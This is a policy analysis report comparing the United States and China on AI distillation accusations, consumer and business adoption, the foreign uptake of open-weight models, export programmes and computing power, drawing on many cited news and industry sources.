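OpenAI's case against Moonshot is small and has limited bearing on Kimi K3. OpenAI logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, in spikes on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but did not say how many attempts had succeeded. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those spikes could have helped only a later model.

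The US government has made the broadest claims of copying. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

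### How China has replied

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a Chinese expert who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September.

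Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

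Reuters also found evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies, which compete with the accused. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities use OpenAI's and other American models to produce training data, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents make a blanket denial hard to believe. But they mostly concern smaller models for specific uses, so they are weaker evidence about how Moonshot or DeepSeek built their best models.

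### New defences and the question of dependence

Anthropic now blocks requests that look like distillation, summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. It said early evidence pointed to a 90% to 99% fall in the data distillers were collecting (International Business Times UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI closed the route used in the July campaign and added checks for leaked reasoning.

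Anthropic's success may have shifted the copying to other companies' models. The same article cites a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on it to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. No one has published records that would confirm this. If the report is right, total copying fell by much less than one would infer from Anthropic's figures.

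None of the disclosures measures how much of China's progress depends on distillation, as *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) also points out. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", and used this to argue for export controls. The exchange counts show that companies went to great lengths to get Claude's outputs, presumably because they were useful, but not how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without them.

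The cleanest test of how much copying helped would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results on private benchmarks. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models. Outsiders could approximate it by taking an open-weight model that has only been pretrained and training it further on a similar amount of data generated by another model. Anthropic says it has found large gains from fewer exchanges than the copying campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that the Chinese models depend heavily on copying, but doesn't show that they do.

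The new defences may provide a rougher test. If Chinese developers have lost most of their access, and distillation was the core of their strategy, their next few models should fall further behind, especially at coding and other skills they had been copying. One release won't be enough to tell, because companies can keep using data they collected earlier. Washington also announced tighter chip restrictions on 16 November, and a growing lag could be due to those instead.

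Outsiders can't use Anthropic's Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. If Chinese developers depend on copying, they should take longer to match abilities found only in those models than abilities any customer can buy. Kimi K3 didn't complete a single ExploitBench attack, which fits that prediction. But Moonshot's unreleased K3.1 Pro scored highly three months later, which suggests that any such delay may be short.

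Even heavy reliance on copying would not make the measured lag wrong, because a model's abilities are just as real if it learned them from a competitor. It would matter more for forecasts, because copying can keep a developer within a few months of the leader at low cost, but moving ahead requires methods that work without a stronger model to copy, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies already use those methods, so evidence of copying doesn't by itself show that they could never take the lead.

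## Adoption at home: consumers, businesses and factories

China has more AI users than the United States has people, and it installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world. American developers earn far more from their models than Chinese developers do. How deeply businesses use AI probably matters more than any of these measures, but the two countries' published figures on it aren't comparable.

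### What counts as adoption

The loosest measure of AI adoption is the share of people who have ever tried it. A stricter measure counts only people who used it in the past week or month. Business surveys can record whether a firm uses AI at all or, with more effort, how much of its work depends on AI. Analysts also count the tokens that models process and the money that customers spend, which indicate how much AI is used but not what it is used for.

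A country can lead on one of these and trail badly on another. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In the first, 80 of every 100 people ask a chatbot occasional questions and use 10,000 tokens a month each. In the second, only 20 of every 100 use AI, but they are programmers whose agents use 10 million tokens a month each. The first country has four times as many users, but the second processes 250 times as many tokens.

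### Counting users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, estimated that China had over 700 million generative AI users in the first half of 2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026), by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, put that at just over half the population. CNNIC had counted 602 million at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

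China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, equal to 36.5% of its population of 1.4 billion and about 46% of its internet users. TechNode's *China’s generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) incorrectly described the 36.5% as a share of internet users.

Companies that track apps get lower numbers because they count only people who open one in a given month. QuestMobile, a Chinese analytics company, found 546 million monthly users of apps built around AI in September, up 82% in a year, according to IT之家's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). Analysys, a competitor, counted 577 million over the summer, according to 김's *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다* (2026).

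Tracking companies report different user numbers even for the same app. QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly Doubao users in June, according to CNA's *Tencent built an empire on WeChat and gaming* (2026). *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports a count of 528 million for the same month from another company, Xsignal. Xsignal included Doubao's website as well as the app, which explains some of the difference. Differences in the companies' tracking methods probably explain the rest.

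| Who counted | What they counted | When (2026) | Users in China | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | Users of generative AI | First half | Over 700 million | Over 50% |
| Analysys | Monthly users of AI phone apps | Summer | 577 million | 41% |
| QuestMobile | Monthly users of apps built around AI | September | 546 million | 39% |
| QuestMobile | Monthly users of device makers' own AI apps | September | 783 million | 56% |
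| Xsignal | Monthly users of Doubao, app and website | June | 528 million | 38% |
| QuestMobile | Monthly users of the Doubao app | September | 419 million | 30% |

The best-known figures for the United States come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the American share at 31.3%, the 21st highest in the world. The share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter and the country stayed 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). China was not in the first-quarter top 25, which ended with Italy at 30.2%, so by Microsoft's estimates it trails the United States.

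That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese app data. Even if a fifth of QuestMobile's 546 million users were younger than 15 or older than 64, the rest would make up about 45% of the roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64.

Microsoft's method probably misses much of China's AI use. It starts with usage data from Microsoft's own software and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems. Infobae's *Ni Estados Unidos ni Europa* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot among the products Microsoft tracks. Over 90% of Chinese users rely mainly on domestic models, TechNode reported. Microsoft also tracks DeepSeek, which is Chinese, but Doubao, another Chinese product, has nearly three times as many users.

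The two sets of figures may also use different thresholds. Microsoft counts only people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026), although Microsoft's own definition mentions no minimum. Doubao's users average 132.5 minutes a month, according to QuestMobile, but heavy users raise that average, so many of the 419 million would fall short of 90 minutes.

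None of these problems affects the comparison of totals, because the United States has only about 340 million people. The app data suggest that a larger share of people also use AI in China, but no American count uses the same method. OpenAI's ChatGPT totals aren't comparable either, because they count weekly users worldwide.

Opinion surveys show a much wider gap in AI use between China and the United States than other evidence supports. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Zilan Qian cites a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which 88% of Chinese respondents and 48% of Americans said they intentionally used AI. CNNIC found that only 36.5% of China's population used generative AI in mid-2025. "AI" is a broader category than generative AI, but the survey's Chinese respondents were probably also much keener on technology than the average Chinese person.

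### A popular app with a weaker model

Doubao shows that an app's number of users depends little on having the best model. In the first half of 2026, it had more users than Qwen (167 million) and DeepSeek (130 million) combined, according to QuestMobile's ranking in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Yet no model from its developer, ByteDance, set a Chinese record on the ECI between January and August. The Chinese models that did were still about four to eight months behind American ones.

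Most people use chatbots for tasks that don't require a frontier model. CNNIC found that 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% use it for images or video and 33% for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. ByteDance's technology is close to the best on such requests. Its Seed 2.0, the Chinese model in Stanford's Arena comparison, was 39 points behind the leading Claude model, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026).

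Doubao also faces little foreign competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Its popularity at home is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against ChatGPT in an open market.

Promotions can also raise user numbers temporarily. Chinese technology companies gave away cash and advertised heavily around the Lunar New Year holiday in February. 杜 and 罗 reported that Qwen's monthly users jumped from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million when the promotion ended. A comparison of the two countries in February would have included over 130 million people who soon stopped using the app.

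Those who stay don't spend long on it. Doubao users average 132.5 minutes a month, or less than four and a half minutes a day, spread over 72 sessions averaging under two minutes. That is about 1% of the 189.8 hours a month that the average Chinese smartphone user spends on mobile apps, according to 聯合新聞網's *超越豆包！紅果短劇用戶9月達4.3億 躍居抖音集團第二大App* (2026). Total time in generative AI apps grew by 978 million hours in the year to September, while time in apps for short dramas, serials with episodes of a minute or two, grew by 13.3 billion hours. Minutes can understate AI's usefulness, though, since a good answer saves time and an agent can work unattended for hours.

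The app's size does show that ByteDance has a lot of computing power and a way to reach people quickly. At 72 sessions per user, Doubao handles about a billion sessions a day. Moonshot struggled to handle far less traffic. Choyleva writes in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that demand for Kimi K3 brought the company close to its computing limits within 48 hours. Moonshot later cut back some consumer services to give priority to paying users.

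ByteDance could therefore put a better model or a capable agent in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight. This reach is a national asset that would become more valuable as the models improve, but it doesn't show that China can build the best model or that its workers get more done.

### Tokens and revenue

China uses 140 trillion tokens a day, according to the *China Internet Development Report 2026*, which 欧阳 (2026) covered in November in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿*. The report's user count of over 600 million matches CNNIC's for the end of 2025, so the token figure may also be several months old.

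If 700 million users shared 140 trillion tokens a day equally, each would use 200,000. Someone who reads answers for four and a half minutes a day gets through perhaps 1,500 tokens. Hidden reasoning and long documents add to that, but probably not a hundredfold. Most of the tokens must therefore come from agents and from software that businesses run in the background. This is some of the best evidence that AI use in China goes well beyond chatbots.

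The number of tokens processed is weaker evidence of useful work, because agents reread so much. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each one creates only 100,000 tokens of new material. But if the model rereads the whole record at every step, it processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens.

The United States has no official total to compare with China's. Chinese media often cite OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* presents OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens for one week in October as the worldwide total for AI models. That is about 25 trillion a day, less than a fifth of China's domestic figure. OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, and most large companies buy directly from a developer or cloud provider.

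American developers are much further ahead in revenue, as Chan told Congress in April. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. Some Chinese developers have high market values too. Zhipu's briefly passed $128 billion in June, CNA reported, but that reflects the profits investors expect rather than current sales.

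Revenue is a poor guide to domestic adoption because it includes foreign customers and depends heavily on price. Choyleva, an economist at Enodo Economics, cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that a typical benchmark test costs $3.16 with Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4-Flash. If American and Chinese customers ran the same number of these tests, the American developer would take in about 100 times as much as the Chinese one. A Chinese firm that runs an open-weight model on its own chips adds nothing to the developer's revenue.

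Still, a business that keeps paying $3 for work it could get done for three cents presumably finds the expensive model much better for at least some tasks. Unlike data on free use, the revenue gap therefore suggests that American models are used for more of the work where quality matters most, in the United States and elsewhere.

Comparisons of AI adoption sometimes include investment figures, which measure money for building AI rather than use of it. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to CIW's summary of Stanford's AI Index. The Chinese figure leaves out state "guidance funds", which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

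### Businesses

More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026, according to CNNIC. China officially classes a manufacturer as "larger" if its annual revenue is at least 20 million yuan, a little under $3 million. The nearest American equivalent is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes, in most industries, whether they used AI in the past two weeks.

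These surveys could give very different results even if businesses in the two countries behaved identically. Suppose 40% of larger firms and 10% of small ones use AI in both countries. A survey of larger firms would find 40% adoption, while a survey of all firms would find 13% if nine-tenths of them were small. The mix of industries also matters, because software and finance firms have more uses for a language model than brickmakers do.

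Neither survey's headline figure measures how extensively adopters use AI. CNNIC says AI is now used at every stage of manufacturing, from design to maintenance, but that doesn't show how many manufacturers use it at all of those stages.

Stanford's AI Index found that China and Europe had the largest increases in the use of generative AI across business functions in 2025, CIW reported. That is a good sign for Chinese adoption, though a country can grow fastest because it started further behind.

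### Factories and robots

China's clearest lead is in industrial robots. It accounted for 54% of the world's new installations in 2024, up from 51.1% the year before, according to CIW, while installations in the United States fell. The size of China's manufacturing sector explains only part of this, since the country produces about 30% of the world's manufacturing output.

Most of these machines don't use the kind of AI discussed so far. A conventional robot arm that welds the same joint on every car, for example, follows a fixed program. The installations show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate and have the engineers and suppliers to do it. That should make it easier to add AI later, but the installations are not a measure of how many factories already use it.

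Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, but the figures for them mostly cover production rather than use. CNNIC expects Chinese companies to build more than 100,000 this year. One of them, AgiBot, had made about 10,000 by the spring, CIW reported, and runs around 100 of its humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, though people operate those 100 by remote control. In the United States, Figure AI's humanoid loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months on a BMW production line, but it operated for only about 1,250 hours. Both countries are still at an early stage of using humanoids, although China can make more of them at lower cost.

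The United States is ahead in self-driving cars. Chan told Congress that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Tesla are widely seen as the world leaders in the technology.

### What "AI Plus" promises

Chinese officials launched the "AI Plus" initiative, or "AI+", in December 2024, eight months before the State Council published its detailed plan for six broad areas of the economy and society. The name recalls "Internet Plus", an earlier campaign to bring traditional industries online. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described AI Plus as mainly a "rallying signal" that tells the rest of the system what Beijing wants and that it is expected to find the resources.

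According to DGA Group's *China's AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government* (2025), mandatory procurement pilots in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen apply more direct pressure by creating demand for AI in healthcare, factory automation and retraining.

The plan's best-known targets are a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) describes them as targets for AI agents, but the State Council's wording also covers "intelligent terminals", such as phones and computers with AI built in. The wording doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of people, devices or firms, and the amount of adoption required depends heavily on which is meant.

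By the most generous measure, China is close to its 70% target. The 783 million people who use device makers' AI apps make up 61% of the 1.28 billion mobile internet users counted by QuestMobile. Their number grew by 16.9% in the past year, and at that rate their share would pass 70% around September 2027. Device makers and phone owners could therefore meet the target through ordinary upgrades, even if no factory changed how it works. AI use among larger manufacturers is just over 30% and would have to more than double to reach the target.

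CNNIC's September report mixes results with announcements. The share of manufacturers using AI is a result, though a shallow one. The report also lists more than 120,000 "high-quality datasets", over 400 models of humanoid robot and several new AI models for agriculture. People could use these, but its summary does not say how many farms have adopted the agricultural models or what difference they made.

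It is also hard to tell how much of the growth is due to the policy. CNNIC's count of users rose by about 266 million in the first half of 2025, before the State Council published its plan, and by only 87 million in the second half. DeepSeek's release of a popular free model that January probably contributed more to the surge. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft found AI use rising in nearly every economy, including many with no comparable programme.

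### Does China lead on adoption?

Choyleva argues that China is betting on the most widely deployed model rather than the smartest one, because AI that is cheap and good enough will spread through factories, logistics and thousands of routine business processes. This would give China a lead in adoption only if more people used AI there than in the United States, Chinese businesses used it at least as deeply as American ones, and the government's programme turned that use into economic gains.

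There is strong evidence that China has more AI users than the United States. China's very high token count and robot installations suggest that it also uses AI more deeply, but American revenue suggests deeper use in the United States. None of these figures measures how much more a typical firm produces because of AI.

Choyleva's own example is a promising use that is still far from wide deployment. On a pig farm in Hebei, researchers tested a robot that finds the right spot near the animal's tail and gives a needle-free vaccine, and 93.3% of the injections succeeded. The trial is impressive, and vaccinating pigs is exactly the kind of mundane work she has in mind. But adoption would also require the robot to be cheaper than a farmhand and to work on farms that the researchers had not prepared.

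Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, has criticised this kind of inference. She argued that many accounts of China's advantages mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and examples for "the whole landscape". She mainly disputes the claim that the United States cannot risk slowing frontier development because China is winning elsewhere, and she lists diffusion among the supposed advantages cited for it.

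Her objection is strongest against the claim that AI Plus will deliver economic gains. A target for 2030 is not evidence about 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment similarly advised American policymakers to mostly ignore the rhetoric and look at what China can achieve in practice. It is reasonable to argue that the programme will work, since Internet Plus came before huge growth in online shopping and ride-hailing. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that Internet Plus mostly connected buyers with existing products. A taxi app finds passengers without changing the driver's job, whereas AI often brings gains only when a firm changes the job itself. China was also slow to adopt some earlier business technologies, which is part of the evidence for the gap described in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024).

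The objection applies much less to the user counts, which measure what people already do. It would also be weaker if China could show that factories using AI had cut defects or raised output more than similar factories without it, which would be better evidence of an adoption lead than another 100 million users.

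## Use of American and Chinese models in other countries

Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads and in traffic on OpenRouter. Neither figure measures how many people in other countries use them, and American companies still win large customers abroad.

A country can have the best model while the rest of the world builds on a competitor's, so foreign use is a separate kind of lead. It brings export sales, influence over technical standards, and sometimes the power to cut off a service that others depend on. According to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026), Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that leadership in AI would have a "lead goose effect". He meant that other countries would follow the leader, as a flock follows the goose at its front.

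### How a model wins users abroad

Price matters most to many buyers. Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers think Claude is better but "will always pick the cheapest one". Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, wanted the largest open model it could get, and DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 31 billion for Google's open Gemma 4.

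Open weights also protect users from losing access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension would not have affected a company running Qwen on its own servers. In September, Zenobia Chan argued in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that continuous availability and local relevance matter more to the region than which country builds the best model.

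Running a large model locally is expensive, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Most small firms would have to rent access to it, but because its weights are published, they can choose among competing hosts.

Cloud and telecoms companies can sell a model together with servers and support. Huawei and Alibaba advertise their AI models and Indonesian partnerships throughout Jakarta's main airport. Models also reach users through phones. In many countries where DeepSeek is popular, it is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

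How well a model handles the local language can also decide whether people use it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) links rising use in Japan to improvements in models' Japanese. Open weights let local developers make such improvements themselves. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEA-LION, Singapore's model for South-east Asian languages, has switched its base from Meta's Llama to Qwen.

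### Price per token and cost per task

Chinese open-weight models are 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones, an OpenRouter employee estimated in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. But a model that is 60% cheaper per token costs just as much per task if it uses two and a half times as many tokens. Failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work cost money too. The cost of a successful result is:

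(cost of tokens per attempt + cost of checking per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed

In February, the most used model on OpenRouter was MiniMax M2.5, which cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model at the time, cost $5 and $25, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026). The table applies those prices to a hypothetical programming job in which Claude uses two million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, while MiniMax uses three times as many tokens and succeeds 40% of the time.

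| Cost | MiniMax M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1.97 | $11.25 |
| One success, without checking | $4.91 | $14.06 |
| One success, with $1 of checking per attempt | $7.41 | $15.31 |
| One success, with $10 of checking per attempt | $29.91 | $26.56 |

Ten minutes of checking costs $10 if the checker earns $60 an hour and $1 if the checker earns $6. Under these assumptions, the Chinese model is the better buy where wages are low and the American one where they are high. This may partly explain why cheap models appeal so much to Indonesian developers.

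Artificial Analysis found a hundredfold gap in cost per test between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. That gap reflects how many tokens each model used, but V4-Flash is a budget model, and the difference between the best American and Chinese models is smaller. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 was much cheaper than its American rivals but more expensive than other Chinese models. The saving can still be large. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saves millions.

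### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

Hugging Face counts a download every time a computer requests a model's files, so a company whose automated tests fetch a small model 1,000 times adds 1,000 downloads even if nobody uses the model, while a bank that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and automated requests inflate the totals for small models most. In February, six small Qwen models together had as many downloads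 as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot.

Chinese models are less dominant among large models. Lambert and Brand found that the American models GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size and time since release, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected.

Published figures for the American share of downloads also vary widely. Lambert and Brand's data imply a share of about 32% in the year to March, while The Wire China put it at 16%, down from 60% four years earlier. The two figures probably cover different models or periods.

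Derived models, which developers make by adapting an existing model, are better evidence of use because they take some work to make. In February, 70% of new derived models were based on Chinese ones. However, many are experiments, and the count includes any with more than five downloads. Researchers have also shifted toward Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family.

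None of these counts separates users in other countries from those in China and the United States.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore handled 85% of the top nine's traffic. The other 80 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models, so the Chinese share of all traffic could be anywhere from 53% to 91%.

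ITC.ua's February headline that Chinese models had captured 61% of the "global market" has the same flaw. The figure was the Chinese models' share of traffic among OpenRouter's top ten models. Those Chinese models handled 44% of all OpenRouter traffic and a much smaller share of AI use worldwide.

OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, which attracts developers who care about price. Suppose 900 firms buy American models directly from the companies that make them and 100 use OpenRouter, and 70 of those 100 choose Chinese models. If every firm uses the same number of tokens, the Chinese share is 70% on OpenRouter but 7% overall.

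Token counts also don't show how much customers spend. In February, Claude's input price was roughly 17 times MiniMax's. If American tokens cost 17 times as much as Chinese ones overall, customers spent about three times as much on the three American models in November's top nine as on the six Chinese ones.

OpenRouter's chief operating officer attributed the success of Chinese open-weight models to heavy use in agents run by American companies. Much of the traffic may therefore come from the United States rather than third countries. This is still a success for China abroad, but it is little evidence of adoption in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil.

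### Country figures and named customers

Microsoft's estimates are more useful for comparing countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the global South. Much of the room for growth is therefore in the South, where price and access matter most.

Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. AI use is low in both, and American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get, so these shares don't show how DeepSeek does in open competition. The estimate for China was 89%, which is hard to reconcile with Doubao's much larger user base there. The estimates for other countries may also leave out important competitors. Data on chatbot use probably don't count Qwen when it runs inside other companies' products.

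Named customers are easier to check, but companies choose which ones to announce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market and that the Indian technology company TCS has agreed to equip 50,000 employees with Claude. That is a larger commitment than thousands of downloads, though the number of licences doesn't show how often people use the model.

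### The two governments' export programmes

The American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, promotes packages of American technology to foreign buyers. A standing consortium must offer AI hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The rules exclude Chinese companies and technology and require the firm that owns or adapts the AI model to be at least 51% American-owned, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026).

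The Commerce Department received 78 applications and in November selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. American officials help the consortia find buyers but do not guarantee contracts, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The consortia also get priority for export licences and federal financing. A second route, for groups formed around a particular deal, was due to open on 30 November. Those groups have to offer only the parts the buyer needs.

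Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. A better test of the program is whether it wins customers who would otherwise buy Chinese technology. The Business Times reported in *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* that Malaysia is leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project and that Huawei wants to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government. American officials were preparing a counterbid in Egypt.

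Selling chips doesn't ensure that buyers use American models. In November the Commerce Department announced a deal allowing Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026), but the Chinese model Qwen would run on most of the same hardware.

China's offer combines cheap or free models with training and diplomacy. In July, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its members include Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and ten African states, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union. China also plans to deploy its Mazu weather-prediction system in 30 countries.

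A thousand training places a year is very few for the developing world. WAICO could matter more as a place to agree on standards, but joining it commits a government to much less than buying a national computing system does.

### If Chinese models became the default

If most foreign developers built on Chinese models, they would write their software and tests around those models, giving Chinese companies more influence over technical standards. The US government wants that influence for itself. Trump's export order is meant to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, CyberScoop reported.

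The security risk depends largely on who runs the model. A service hosted by DeepSeek sends users' requests to DeepSeek, whereas a copy on a bank's own computers can work without contacting China, though it could still contain hidden behaviour. Mail & Guardian's *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026) argues that open models let local researchers check the models for themselves. However, a model's weights are billions of numbers, not readable instructions, so even extensive testing may not rule out a hidden trigger.

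Political censorship can also be built into the weights. Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or they repeat the official line. Developers can train much of this out, but many won't bother for a customer-service bot. The Wire China found less concern about Chinese AI in South-east Asia than in the West, and some people there argued that American AI is just as bad.

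However, open weights give a model's developer little control over users, who can keep their copies whatever the developer does and can quickly switch to another model. The share of new derivative models built on Llama fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, and Qwen could lose share the same way if a better American model came out. Chinese influence would last longer if customers also bought Huawei's chips or Alibaba's cloud services, which are harder to replace.

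### Closed Chinese flagships

Some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and Qwen3-Max the year before. Alibaba can still attract developers with small open models and charge for its best one. DeepSeek publishes weights, but in August it significantly raised hosted-service prices for its newest flagship models, Global Times reported.

Chinese companies would gain revenue and control by closing their models, but would lose one of their main advantages abroad. A foreign firm that relied on Qwen4-Max could lose access because of a decision in Beijing, as Claude's users did because of a decision in Washington. Alibaba would also need enough chips to serve every customer.

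Moonshot still publishes the weights of its flagship models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, existing copies would keep working but would soon fall behind newer models. People using those copies would then have to pay for a closed model or switch to an open one from another developer, perhaps Nvidia's Nemotron.

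## Computing power: chips, data centres and electricity

Analysts estimate that the United States has from about two to 16 times as much computing power as China, depending on what they count. China has plenty of electricity and builds data centres quickly, but it can't make or buy enough good chips to fill them.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, a chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the connections between chips, all of which affect how much of the peak speed a developer gets.

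The table gives recent estimates of the chips a country's companies produce, the chips installed in that country, the size of the largest single site and the compute available to one developer.

| Quantity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100e | Huawei: 880,000 H100e |
| AI chips installed | Very roughly 17 million H100e | About 3.6 million H100e |
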